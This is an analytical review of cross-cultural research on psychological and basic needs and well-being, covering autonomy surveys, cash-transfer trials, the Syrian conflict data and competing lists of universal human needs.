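| Metric | How far answers rise when a need is better satisfied | How strongly a need predicts well-being |
| Scalar, or "strong" | The answers given by people whose needs are equally satisfied | National averages |

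If people in one country modestly rate their autonomy half a point lower than equally autonomous people elsewhere do, the country's average will be misleadingly low. But its more autonomous people will still rate themselves higher than their neighbours do, so researchers can see how well autonomy predicts well-being there.

Comparing countries is harder still if the same rise in autonomy changes people's answers more in one country than in another. Suppose it raises answers by a full point in one country but only half a point in another. A one-point difference in the second country then represents twice as much autonomy, so each point will seem to bring twice the gain in well-being, even if autonomy has the same benefit in both countries.

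Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested the questionnaire with 76,597 people in 32 countries, using 22 languages. They found support for its six-part structure and described its invariance (how similarly it works across groups) as "partial-to-strong". Strong invariance allows researchers to compare national averages as well as links with well-being. If invariance is only partial, some questions work differently in different groups, and researchers can make comparisons only if enough of the other questions work alike and their statistical model allows for those that don't. It would therefore be unwise to rank the 32 countries by autonomy simply by adding up everyone's answers.

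Comparing how strongly needs predict well-being is safer because it doesn't require scalar invariance. But the questions about well-being have to pass the same test as the questions about needs, since a fault in either measure can make the link between them look stronger or weaker than it is.

The participants came from the International Sex Survey, and people who volunteer for a long survey about sex may not be typical of their countries. This matters less for testing a questionnaire than for estimating how autonomous people in a country are. The result also isn't direct evidence about whether the needs are universal, because a questionnaire could measure autonomy perfectly in a country where autonomy benefited no one.

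### Twenty-seven European countries

For a test with larger and more representative samples, Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe*, used interviews with 48,550 people from the 2012–2013 round of the European Social Survey. They picked nine of its questions to measure the three needs. These are the simple correlations across all the countries, with household income for comparison:

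| | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Meaning in life | Symptoms of depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.23 |
| Competence | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.39 |
| Relatedness | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| All three needs | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.46 |
| Household income | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.22 |

In all 27 countries, people with higher scores on each need were happier, more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, and found their lives more worthwhile. A model that let the strength of these links differ between countries fitted the data better than one that forced it to be equal, but Martela and colleagues judged the differences fairly small. With so many respondents, even small differences make the equal-strength model fit worse.

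The European data can't show which need matters most. Autonomy looks the least important in the table, but it was also the worst measured. Its score came from two questions, on time and freedom, which Waterschoot and Ryan also used. The score's reliability was 0.36, which implies that answers to the two questions had a correlation of only about 0.22. Correcting for noise in the need scores would raise the correlations with life satisfaction to about 0.43 for autonomy, 0.53 for competence and 0.46 for relatedness, which would close most of the gap between autonomy and relatedness. When the researchers put all three needs in one model, autonomy was the strongest predictor of life satisfaction, but the model fitted poorly and they advise caution in interpreting it.

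Some of the other figures are probably too high. In the full model, people who were one standard deviation higher on need satisfaction were 0.86 standard deviations higher on happiness. Correcting the simple correlation of 0.53 for noise in both measures gives only about 0.72. The difference may come from estimating need and happiness scores in the same model, which tends to make them more alike. Comparing the needs as predictors of meaning also unfairly favors competence, because the question about feeling accomplishment from what one does is very close to the one about whether what one does is worthwhile.

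Europeans with higher household incomes had somewhat higher competence and relatedness, but autonomy had no correlation with income (0.01). This lack of correlation bears on the idea that autonomy is a luxury for the well-off, and may arise because richer people are freer to decide how to live but have less time for what they enjoy.

The questions met a reasonable standard for metric invariance but not for scalar invariance, so the data can be used to compare how strongly the needs are linked to well-being in different countries, but not to compare how autonomous people are in each. A greater limitation is that all the countries are European. They differ a good deal in wealth and individualism, but much less than countries worldwide do, and cultural psychologists would expect the clearest exceptions outside Europe.

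### Young people in collectivist countries

Vite and colleagues combined the results of 90 reports on schoolchildren, from nursery age to the end of secondary school. On average, children whose need for autonomy was satisfied had higher well-being and fewer problems such as depression and burnout, while the opposite was true of those whose need was frustrated. The researchers left out studies that measured only whether children had choices, to avoid confusing autonomy with independence.

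The link between autonomy and well-being was stronger in East Asia than in the United States, Canada or Northern Europe, and stronger in more collectivist countries generally. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how reliable the measures were and whether a journal had published each study. This is the opposite of what cultural matching predicts, but it is consistent with compensation. Carol Lee and other researchers had found a similar pattern within the United States, where autonomy was more closely associated with engagement in schoolwork among Latino students than among white students.

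But compensation doesn't fit all the results. Satisfying the need for autonomy was more strongly linked to low levels of depression and similar problems in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe. If autonomy did more for East Asian pupils because they had less of it, it should also have protected them better against these problems. Autonomy may mainly add to enjoyment in one setting and mainly prevent distress in another, but nobody predicted that pattern, and differences between the questionnaires in the pooled studies could also explain it.

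Neither finding supports strict relativism. Autonomy had one of its strongest links with well-being among pupils in East Asia, where relativists would expect it to matter least.

### Sixty-six countries

The widest recent test suggests the opposite. Frank Martela, Mohsen Joshanloo and Kuba Krys (2026) used World Values Survey interviews from 2017 to 2023 with nearly 100,000 people in 66 countries. According to Aalto University's *Having autonomy in your life is more important in wealthier countries*, they measured autonomy with one question, about "how much freedom of choice and control" people feel they have over how their lives turn out. Two other questions covered happiness and life satisfaction.

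People who reported more freedom and control had higher well-being in nearly all the countries studied, but the link was stronger in richer and more individualist ones. Particle.news' *Global Study Finds Autonomy Tied to Happiness Worldwide* reports that autonomy had no significant link with happiness in Nigeria or Lebanon, or with life satisfaction in Iraq. National wealth accounted for roughly a third of the differences between countries in how closely autonomy and happiness were linked.

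Small samples are unlikely to explain the exceptions. The survey averaged about 1,500 people per country, enough to detect even a correlation of 0.1 in most cases. Any link in Nigeria or Lebanon must therefore be weak, at least as measured by this question. But Nigeria and Lebanon were the only exceptions among 66 countries on one measure, and a different country was the exception on the other, so none of the three seems to be a country where autonomy is unrelated to well-being in general.

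In *Beyond God and Government*, an older study of the same question, Nguyen, McPhetres and Deci (2020) analysed answers from 490,579 people in 104 countries between 1981 and 2014. They expected personal control to matter more under worse economic conditions, but its link with well-being was positive at all levels of GDP. This need not contradict the finding about wealth, because they measured each country's GDP relative to its own average over the years. Their result shows that the link survives when a country is poorer than usual, but not that it is as strong in Nigeria as in Norway.

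As in Fischer and Boer's study, wealth is hard to separate from individualism. Martela, Joshanloo and Krys used the Global Collectivism Index, which is based on behaviour such as sharing a household or a vehicle, and so avoids some problems with asking people about their attitudes. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) describes research with 12,000 people in 100 cultures which suggests that older surveys mixed up warm feelings towards one's group with binding duties to it. That may be why Americans had seemed as collectivist as people in China or Japan. But people also share homes and vehicles because they can't afford their own, so the behavioural index is probably tied to wealth even more closely than attitudes are.

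The choice of outcome may also favour individualist countries. Krys (2020), in *Personal Life Satisfaction as a Measure of Societal Happiness*, argues that asking people how satisfied they are with their own lives reflects an individualist idea of happiness. Using data from 13,009 people in fifty countries, he compared personal life satisfaction with three kinds of happiness that fit collectivist cultures better. Autonomy might be linked differently to the happiness of one's family, for example, than to personal life satisfaction.

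Research by Jason Payne and Ulrich Schimmack suggests why autonomy might predict life satisfaction better in some countries than in others. *Not Money or Pleasure* (Vartan, 2026) reports that they surveyed more than 1,200 adults in Canada and the United Kingdom. Competence and relatedness were associated with life satisfaction mainly because they went with better feelings. Autonomy was associated with life satisfaction even among people who felt equally good, which suggests that people may also judge their lives by whether they chose them. If that standard is common in Canada but rare in Iraq, autonomy will predict life satisfaction better in Canada, even if acting freely feels just as good in Iraq. Nobody has yet repeated the study outside the West.

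Measurement error may also help explain why the link between autonomy and well-being is weaker in poor countries, since answers seem to be noisier in some of them. If the autonomy question had a reliability of 0.7 in rich countries and 0.4 in poor ones, a true correlation of 0.5 everywhere would appear as about 0.42 in rich countries and 0.32 in poor ones, even with perfect measures of well-being. The link between social support and well-being was also weaker in poor countries, though people there presumably value friendship just as much. Whatever weakens that link, whether noise or more urgent material problems, may also weaken the link between autonomy and well-being.

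Martela concludes that very poor countries should often concentrate on becoming richer, and give autonomy more attention as they do. The first part is reasonable if it means that income brings large gains when people are very poor. But the findings don't show that poor people can do without autonomy, because the link was weaker in most of these countries, not absent, and a weaker correlation may not mean a smaller benefit.

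### Why the two results may conflict

The most obvious difference between the review of young people and the 66-country study is the participants' age. Parents and teachers make many decisions for children in every country, and most children don't have to earn a living. A pupil in a poor country may therefore benefit as much from a teacher who listens as a pupil in a rich one does. Among adults in the same poor country, food prices or the risk of violence may account for so much of the differences in well-being that autonomy predicts less of them.

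The studies also asked different questions. Most of the research on young people used sets of questions about acting willingly. The World Values Survey uses a single question that combines freedom of choice with control over how life turns out. Martela, Joshanloo and Krys treat it as a measure of autonomy, while Nguyen and colleagues call it personal control and connect it with competence as well. A farmer may work her land willingly but have little control over her life because it depends on the rain. She would score high on the first kind of measure and low on the second. Researchers also can't test a single question for measurement invariance in the usual way, because the test depends on how answers to several questions are related. The good results for the needs questionnaire therefore don't apply to the 66-country study.

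Finally, "collectivist" may refer to different places in the review and the World Values Survey. The review's clearest contrast was with East Asia, where Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are rich, while many of the collectivist countries in the survey are poor. The invented correlations below show how this difference could reverse the result.

| Type of country | Number of countries | Correlation between autonomy and well-being |
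|---|---|---|
| Rich and individualist | 20 | 0.35 |
| Rich and collectivist | 6 | 0.40 |
| Poor and collectivist | 40 | 0.25 |

In this example, poverty weakens the link and collectivism slightly strengthens it. Among the rich countries alone, the link is stronger in the collectivist ones. Across all 66 countries, however, it averages 0.27 in collectivist countries and 0.35 in individualist ones, which would wrongly suggest that collectivism weakens it.

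Researchers could test why the results conflict by giving both the full needs questionnaire and the World Values Survey question to teenagers and adults in countries such as Japan, Nigeria, Iraq and Canada. If age explains the conflict, the link with well-being should be weak among Nigerian adults but not among Nigerian teenagers, whichever measure is used. If the conflict comes from using a single question, the full questionnaire should predict well-being about as well in Nigeria as in Canada. If poverty matters more than collectivism, Japan's results should be closer to Canada's than to Nigeria's.

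## Does meeting a need cause well-being to rise?

Giving money to poor households usually makes people a little happier and more satisfied with their lives, so meeting basic needs probably does raise well-being. In rich countries the results conflict. Three years of monthly payments made no lasting difference to a group of Americans but made a large difference to a group of Germans. The evidence on friendship, competence and autonomy comes mostly from short experiments and from repeated surveys of the same people. Few studies have tested the effect of respect or safety by itself.

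### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose villagers with a close friend place themselves 0.6 of a step higher on the ladder than those without one. The friend may have made their lives better. But cheerful villagers may also make friends more easily, or be more willing to describe an ordinary neighbour as someone they can count on. Or some villagers may have inherited a temperament that both attracts friends and makes them like their lives. In that last case, finding a friend for a lonely villager would not raise her ladder answer. All three would produce the same correlation, and more than one can be true at once.

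| Evidence | Could happy people secure or report more fulfilment? | Could temperament explain the link? |
|---|---|---|
| One survey | Yes | Yes |
| The same people surveyed twice | Less easily, because the need comes first | In part |
| A country before and after a disaster | Yes, if misery colours people's answers about their needs | Hardly, unless different kinds of people answer |
| An experiment that assigns help at random | Not as an explanation of the help's effect | No |

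Random assignment is useful because it gives cheerful and gloomy people the same chance of receiving help. But researchers can only assign things like money or training, which affect more than one need. A cash payment can buy food, clear a debt or let someone leave a bad job. If recipients become happier, the money was the cause, but showing that food was the reason requires further evidence.

### Cash for poor households

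*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After an average of two years, people who received cash scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on subjective well-being and 0.07 standard deviations higher on mental health than people who did not. If ladder answers have a standard deviation of 2 steps, the difference in well-being is about a quarter of a step. Both effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and larger payments had larger effects.

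The payments were also small. *The impact of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing and mental health* (McGuire, Bach-Mortensen and Kaiser, 2020), an earlier version of the review, covered 37 studies with an average payment of $38 a month, adjusted for local prices. Each additional $100 a month predicted an effect 0.08 standard deviations larger. The review found no significant sign that the payments made other people in the area less happy. If they had, envious neighbours in the comparison group would have made the payments look more helpful than they were. Only 22 of the 37 studies used random assignment and only nine mentioned a plan registered in advance, which weakens the evidence.

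It is less clear that the rise in well-being comes from better food and shelter. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) found across 72 programmes that payments improved both food security and psychological well-being. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) followed 3,365 very poor households in Malawi, where a randomly chosen half of the village clusters received payments. After 17 months, caregivers in households that received payments were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to expect a better future. Food security did not explain the gain by itself, and neither did total consumption, resilience or hope.

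Food could still be one of several reasons why money makes people happier. Another may be that they feel less poor compared with their neighbours. *Does Money Buy Happiness?*, a randomised study in 90 rural communities in Zambia, found that payments increased happiness among women in poor households by 7.5 percentage points after three years and 10 points after four. It also suggested that how the women thought their households compared with others nearby was important, and money can change that even if nobody eats better.

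### Ten thousand dollars each

In *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, Dwyer and Dunn (2022) tested a much larger sum. Anonymous donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, and the psychologists compared them with a group who received nothing. The recipients' happiness rose, and the effects lasted at least six months, according to Kaiser and Oswald (2022) in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*.

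Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* reports that recipients in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya gained three times as much happiness from the money as those in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. People who earned $10,000 a year gained twice as much as those who earned $100,000. This is consistent with money mattering most to people with unmet needs. But people earning $100,000 also gained, and they are rarely short of food, so money must also help in other ways. The recipients had answered a Twitter invitation to join a "mystery experiment", so few were probably among the poorest people in their countries.

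Kaiser and Oswald warn that "three times as much" depends on how people use the answer scale. Some people may treat a happiness scale like school marks and almost never give the top score. If so, recipients who were already happy could gain as much as the others but report a smaller gain. The finding that the gifts raised well-being still holds, but the sizes of the gains are harder to compare. The same problem affects any claim that a need matters twice as much in one country as in another.

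### Monthly payments in two rich countries

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois. For three years, two non-profit organizations gave $1,000 a month to a random 1,000 of them and $50 a month to the rest, who served as the control group. In the first year, the $1,000 group was more satisfied than the control group and had a better balance of positive and negative feelings. These gains shrank in the second year, and by the end the $1,000 group was slightly worse off than the control group, though chance could explain that difference.

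*Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), which studied the same trial, found large but, again, short-lived improvements in food security and stress. This fits the idea that well-being rises while a need is better met and falls back when it no longer is. But the same pattern would appear if people felt relieved for a while and so worried less about everything, including food.

In *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, Vivalt calls adaptation, the tendency to get used to improvements, a strong candidate for why the gains faded, but lists several other possible explanations. Recipients may have expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Some stopped working, which could make unexpected bills harder to pay. Incomes also rose in both groups, so the payments became a smaller share of people's income.

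The result is less surprising than it looks, because the payments raised household income by only about 17%. They equalled 40% of the average household's income before the study, but during the study the control group's household income averaged about $48,000 a year. The better-paid group received $11,400 a year more than the control group, but their households' other income fell by 28 cents for each dollar of payment, leaving a net gain of about $8,200. In the World Poll data from 80 countries, people with twice the income were 0.30 points more satisfied with their lives, so a 17% gain predicts a difference of only 0.07 points. The trial's estimate was −0.04, with a margin of error from about −0.14 to 0.06. That range narrowly excludes the predicted gain, which is some evidence that the correlation between income and life satisfaction overstates the effect of money, but it doesn't show that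 money has no effect.

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects in Germany. For three years, a charity paid €1,200 a month to 107 people, selected at random within groups of similar applicants. Another 1,580 people were the control group. All of them lived alone at the start, and nearly all had paid work. The recipients' general life satisfaction rose by 0.35 standard deviations compared with the control group. Eighteen months after the last payment, they still scored well above the control group on a combined index of mental health, purpose and satisfaction.

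Most of these Germans could already afford food, so the money probably raised their well-being in some other way. Recipients saved over a third of it, spent about 1.3 more hours a week with friends, and felt 0.32 standard deviations more autonomous. The money may have raised well-being by meeting these psychosocial needs. The trial cannot confirm this because it randomized only who received money. People who became happier for another reason may have felt more autonomous as a result.

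Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments worked better because each recipient controlled all the money, whereas the American payments went to households of about three people. They also note that the American group, unlike the German one, worked less during the trial, and that Germans have better public health insurance. Any of these explanations could be right, since the two trials differ in many ways. The German estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.19 to 0.51, and the researchers had not listed their survey measures of well-being when they registered the trial. Gratitude is a less likely explanation, because the Americans had the same reason to sound thankful and reported no lasting gain.

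The American result is the more typical one. Bohmann and colleagues list several other trials in rich countries that found no lasting improvement in mental health, including a US trial of one-time payments of $500 or $2,000. Romero et al. (2021) pooled trials of economic help and found an average psychological benefit of 0.067 standard deviations in high-income countries and 0.115 in poorer ones. Part of that gap arose because the poorer countries had more of the most effective kinds of programme.

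### Does money change feelings less than life evaluation?

In surveys, income predicts people's ratings of their lives much better than it predicts how they felt yesterday. If money causes this pattern, experiments should also show a larger effect on life evaluation than on daily feelings. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The Swedish figures come from a study of lottery winners that Bohmann and colleagues describe.

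| Source of money | Life evaluation | Feelings or mental health |
|---|---|---|
| American payments, average over three years | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| German payments, average over three years | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Swedish lottery, per $100,000 won | 0.03 | No improvement |

Only the Swedish result fits the surveys. The German payments improved feelings about as much as life satisfaction, at least on a questionnaire that asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm and rested. The American payments had no lasting effect on either.

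The review of poorer countries does not settle the question. Its figure of 0.13 for subjective well-being combines life satisfaction with happiness, and its figure of 0.07 for mental health mostly reflects depression and distress. The two figures suggest that money adds to well-being more than it relieves distress, which would match the weak link between income and negative feelings. Dwyer and Dunn asked about life satisfaction and feelings separately, but their main figures combine the two.

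The experiments give little support to the idea that money improves how people judge their lives but not how they feel day to day. Some of the gap between the two in surveys may come from other things rich people have, such as status, or from how the questions are asked.

### Syria before and during the war

Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose their safety, but whole populations lose it in wars. *The impact of the Syrian conflict on population well-being* (Cheung, Kube, Tay, Diener and colleagues, 2020) compares Gallup interviews conducted with 11,452 people in Syria between 2008 and 2015, before and after the conflict began in 2011.

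| | 2008 | 2010 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ladder answer | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Positive feelings yesterday | 63% | 51% | 38% | 36% |
| Negative feelings yesterday | 38% | 26% | 65% | 62% |
| Lacked money for food in the past year | 16% | No data | 57% | 48% |
| Had someone to count on | 71% | 93% | 59% | 46% |
| Treated with respect yesterday | 81% | 88% | 61% | 57% |
| Satisfied with their freedom | 66% | 65% | 46% | 45% |

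Cheung and colleagues fitted a trend across the whole period and estimated that Syria's average ladder answer had halved, from 5.15 to 2.55, a fall of 1.1 standard deviations and about twice the usual fall after a bereavement. This may overstate the war's effect, because the trend includes a drop of almost a step before the war. Between 2010 and 2013, the yearly average fell by 1.8 steps, which is still a very large fall. On 11 of the 13 measures in the study, Syria's decline was the worst of 163 countries. The next largest fall in ladder answers, in Venezuela, was less than half as big.

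Reverse causation can explain little of this. Discontent may have helped start the protests of 2011, but it did not destroy people's homes. Temperament is also an unlikely cause, since a population's character does not change in three years. However, Gallup interviewed different people each time, and 5.6 million of Syria's 22 million people eventually left as refugees, so the average could have fallen because the happiest people left. But even if a quarter of the population had left by 2013, their average ladder answer would have had to be about 9.8 for their departure to account for the fall.

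The real decline was probably larger than the interviews show, because interviewers avoided the most dangerous places. The 2013 sample represented only 66% of the population. Yet the share of people reporting physical pain fell from 38% in 2008 to 15% in 2015. Cheung and colleagues suggest that people may stop mentioning minor pains when their neighbours have suffered terrible injuries. If so, people's standards for other answers may have shifted too.

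The study is the best evidence that losing safety harms well-being, but it cannot separate the loss of safety from the other losses the war caused. None of its 13 measures was about crime or feeling safe. It also cannot show that a loss of respect lowered well-being. Soldiers and officials may have treated people worse, but miserable people may also have remembered more slights.

Two further results suggest that people's well-being doesn't depend only on their own needs. In 2013 and 2015, Syrians whose households had suffered death, injury, displacement or loss of their main income reported about the same well-being as other Syrians, although they had more trouble affording food and shelter. Living in a country at war seems to have hurt everyone's well-being. Similarly, people elsewhere rate their lives lower when their compatriots lack food.

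The other result favours Maslow. Before the war, Syrians with someone to count on had higher well-being than those without, but this advantage disappeared during the war. Friendship may therefore improve well-being less when people are no longer safe, even though it seems to help people in ordinary poverty. The advantage may also have disappeared because people with many close relatives had more people to fear for.

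### Leaving people out and supporting them

Because psychologists cannot take away someone's friends, they study exclusion by leaving people out of a game. In Cyberball, which Kipling Williams and his colleagues devised, a volunteer plays catch on a computer with two other players, who are really part of the program. The other players soon stop throwing the ball to some volunteers, chosen at random. Within minutes, these volunteers feel worse and report less sense of belonging, self-esteem and control than those who stay in the game.

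Because volunteers are left out at random, neither temperament nor an earlier bad mood can explain the difference. But the effect is brief, and an unmet want can also cause a few minutes of disappointment. Baumeister and Leary's test for a need was lasting damage. In 2004, Lisa Zadro, Williams and Rick Richardson found that volunteers reacted in much the same way when they knew that a computer controlled the other players. These volunteers had lost no relationship, so the game may measure immediate distress at being excluded more than the effects of having few friends. Most volunteers in these experiments have been students in Western countries.

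Researchers can test the benefits of support over a longer period by training teachers or managers. In South Korea, Sung Hyeon Cheon, Johnmarshall Reeve and their colleagues randomly assigned physical education teachers to learn a more supportive style, which included explaining the reasons for tasks and listening to complaints. Their pupils later reported that their psychological needs were better met and that they were more engaged in class than other teachers' pupils. Patricia Hardré and Reeve trained managers at a large American company in a similar way, and the managers' employees became more engaged in their work.

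These experiments show that other people can influence whether someone's needs are met. They are weaker evidence about well-being, because a pupil can be absorbed in a gym lesson and still be unhappy with life. A supportive teacher also tends to improve autonomy, competence and relatedness together, so the experiments cannot show which of them matters. Martela and Ryan cite a study that surveyed high-school pupils three times and found that need satisfaction fully accounted for the link between supportive teaching and engagement. But the study did not assign need satisfaction at random, so its evidence that meeting needs raises engagement rests on a statistical model.

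The small experiment with Syrian refugees in Jordan came closer to well-being itself, because its activities also reduced symptoms of depression.

### Asking the same people twice

*The Global Flourishing Study* describes a survey that follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries on all six populated continents. According to *A cross-national analysis of childhood predictors of daily smoking in adulthood*, most of the first interviews took place in 2023, and annual follow-ups were planned from 2024 to 2027. Researchers can therefore track individuals over time, which they can't do with the World Poll.

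*Personality, Basic Psychological Needs, and Well-Being Across 22 Countries*, a preprint that uses two rounds of this survey, asks whether people whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness are better satisfied have higher well-being later. The basic calculation is:

later well-being = constant + *b* × earlier need satisfaction + *c* × earlier well-being

If *b* is above zero, then among people who began with the same well-being, those whose needs were better satisfied had higher well-being later. In the preprint, the needs "robustly predicted" later life satisfaction, happiness and sense that life is worthwhile. This counts against the simplest form of reverse causation, in which people report satisfied needs only because they are already happy.

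Accounting for people's earlier answers about well-being does not fully rule out temperament, because those answers are noisy. Suppose everyone's true well-being depends only on temperament and never changes. Suppose also that need satisfaction has a correlation of 0.5 with true well-being but no effect on it, and that well-being answers have a reliability of 0.65. Someone having an unusually bad day at the first interview will seem less happy than she really is. If her needs are satisfied, that helps to predict a higher answer next time. Among people with the same earlier answers, those one standard deviation higher on need satisfaction would score 0.17 standard deviations higher on later well-being, even though meeting their needs had no effect.

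A third factor can also affect both a person's answers about needs at one time and their answers about well-being later. *The Portuguese Validation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* surveyed students in October 2013 and again the following July, after their university entrance exams. Being well prepared might make a student feel competent in October and, through better exam results, happy in July, even if feeling competent did nothing for her happiness.

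With three or more rounds of data, researchers can separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. They can then test whether a woman becomes happier after a year in which she felt more autonomous than usual. They should also test the reverse, whether a happier year comes before a rise in autonomy. If both are true, meeting needs and well-being may reinforce each other. Even with more rounds, researchers cannot rule out that an outside event, such as a new job, changed autonomy first and happiness later.

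### How strong is the evidence for each need?

| Need | Evidence that meeting it raises well-being | Where researchers gathered it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | Strong that cash helps poor people; moderate that food and shelter are the reason | Mostly Africa, with some studies in Latin America and Asia |
| Safety | Moderate that losing it does harm, but only together with other losses | Syria |
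| Social support | Strong for the brief effects of exclusion; weak for the lasting effects of friendship | Exclusion mostly in Western countries; repeated surveys in 22 countries |
| Autonomy | Moderate, from cash payments, training and repeated surveys | Germany, South Korea, the United States and the 22 countries |
| Mastery or competence | Weak to moderate, from training and repeated surveys | South Korea, the United States and the 22 countries |
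| Respect | Weak, because no experiment described here changed respect alone | Syria |

The strongest experiments on basic needs come from poor countries, while most of those on psychosocial needs come from rich ones. A supportive teacher or boss may therefore do more or less for people in Malawi than in South Korea. The repeated surveys cover a wider range of cultures, including Nigeria, Kenya, Tanzania, India and Indonesia, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Researchers could fill the largest gap by running trials in those countries in which they train teachers or managers and then ask people about their lives as well as their work.

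## Which needs could stand on a list for all cultures?

Food, health, safety, close relationships, learning and some freedom to run one's own life appear in some form on most of the best-known lists of human needs, even though the lists rest on different ideas of what a need is. The lists differ more on meaning, status and finding a partner. Well-being surveys cannot settle these differences alone, because they miss some needs and pick up some things people want but don't need, but they can reveal gaps in a list that theorists thought was complete.

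### Five starting points

Self-determination theorists list autonomy, competence and relatedness as needs because they hold that psychological health and well-being depend on experiencing them. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, sets out a theory he developed with Len Doyal that starts from harm instead. They define serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good". Whether people want to farm, pray, raise children or overthrow a government, they have to be healthy enough to act and able to form aims and carry them out. Doyal and Gough therefore name two basic needs, health and autonomy. They use autonomy to mean the ability to make informed choices, which requires reasonable mental health, an understanding of one's own culture and some real opportunities.

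One objection is that cultures disagree about what counts as illness. Gough responds with the example of tuberculosis. One family may blame a curse and another a bacterium, but the disease disables the sick person in similar ways, and both families will usually see that something is wrong. He makes the same argument about severe depression, which brings hopelessness, indecision and lack of energy in every culture, whatever people call it.

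The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef and his colleagues developed their list in the 1980s for community development in Latin America. It has nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness (time to rest and play), creation, identity and freedom. Local groups fill in a grid showing what helps them meet each need. *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs* (2023) reports that people still use the model in many settings 35 years later. But while the groups decide how to meet the needs, Max-Neef and his colleagues chose the nine needs themselves. They relied largely on common sense and admitted that they had little evidence that the same needs exist in every culture and period. The model's popularity shows that people find the list useful, but not that everyone has these needs.

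The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, or things people should have a real opportunity to do or be, that she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires. They include bodily health, affiliation, play, and living in contact with animals and nature. Because these are opportunities, a starving man lacks something on her list, but a monk who fasts by choice does not. Her approach depends on judgements about dignity, so survey data can inform it but could hardly refute it. Gough argues that capabilities rest on needs, and points out that Nussbaum appeals to "what human beings need for fully human living".

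In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) give a human motive its own place only if it helped our ancestors solve a distinct problem. Hunger, safety, belonging and status pass this test, but self-actualization does not. The researchers think the drive to use one's talents is part of the drives for status and mating. Musicians may play for the love of it, but John Lennon's talent also brought him fame, money and romantic interest. Kenrick and colleagues replaced self-actualization at the top of Maslow's pyramid with finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting.

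*What Happened to Self-Actualization? (2010)*, a reply, welcomes the evolutionary approach but calls this removal premature. For a list of needs, the reply is right, because the reason a motive evolved doesn't tell us what people lose today if they can't act on it. A talented pianist who has to give up music may suffer even if her talent never had a separate evolutionary purpose, and a man who never has children may live very well.

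### Where the lists agree

The table compares the five approaches. The entries for self-determination theory cover only psychological needs.

| Candidate | Self-determination theory | Doyal and Gough | Max-Neef | Nussbaum | Kenrick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Outside its scope | Basic need | Part of subsistence | Yes | Yes, as bodily needs |
| Safety | No | Yes | Protection | Yes, as bodily integrity | Yes |
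| Close relationships | Relatedness | Yes | Affection | Affiliation | Yes, in several forms |
| Learning and skill | Competence | Education | Understanding and creation | Yes | Partly, as a route to status |
| Freedom | Autonomy | Basic need | Freedom | Yes | Not separately |
| Meaning | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately | Partly, as planning one's own life | Not separately |
| Family care | Part of relatedness | Mainly the child's security | Part of affection | Part of affiliation | Parenting |
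| Status | No | No | No | Equal respect, not rank | Yes |

Broad agreement like this is common. Gough cites research by Sabina Alkire, who found 39 lists of what makes up human development, and a wide overlap among the nine she examined closely. He also notes that he and Doyal reached their conclusions independently of the self-determination theorists, which makes the overlap between those two lists more impressive. But broad headings are easy to match. Gough pairs his own "participation" with Nussbaum's "affiliation", and either word could cover a marriage, a trade union or a football club. Most of the people behind these lists also come from universities in Europe and the Americas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among theorists from many cultures would be.

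Some disagreements concern who has the need. Doyal and Gough emphasise a child's need for security, while Kenrick and colleagues emphasise a parent's motive to provide it. Being cared for in childhood belongs on a universal list more clearly than being a parent does, because a young child without care will come to serious harm, while an adult with nobody to care for usually will not.

Status is a poor candidate for a different reason. If status means rank, a society can't give everyone more of it, since one person can rise only if others fall. Kenrick and colleagues distinguish dominance, which people gain through threats, from prestige, which others freely give to someone with valuable skills, but even prestige depends on standing out. A society can, however, treat everyone with respect, so respect could go on the list.

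### Needs that surveys miss

Something can predict reported well-being without being a need. Owning televisions and computers predicted life evaluation in Diener and colleagues' data, and owning a holiday home might too.

A need can belong on the list without being closely related to reported well-being. Safety had little relation to well-being in the Gallup data, yet assault injures people whatever they say about their lives. Other needs are so widely met that hardly anyone notices them. In *The typicality effect in basic needs*, researchers asked people to list basic needs and then to judge how well various items fitted the term. Air came seventh in the lists but second when people judged the items. People know that air is a need, but it doesn't come to mind quickly, so survey designers could easily overlook it.

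People also adapt to deprivation, which is a harder problem. Two sisters, for example, might both be unable to read the label on a bottle of medicine. The elder grew up when no girl in the village went to school, so she never expected to go, and she puts herself on step 6 of the ladder. The younger had to leave school at eight while her friends stayed on, and she puts herself on step 4. Their answers reflect how disappointed they are more than how much they have lost. A government that relied on the ladder would conclude that only the younger sister needed help.

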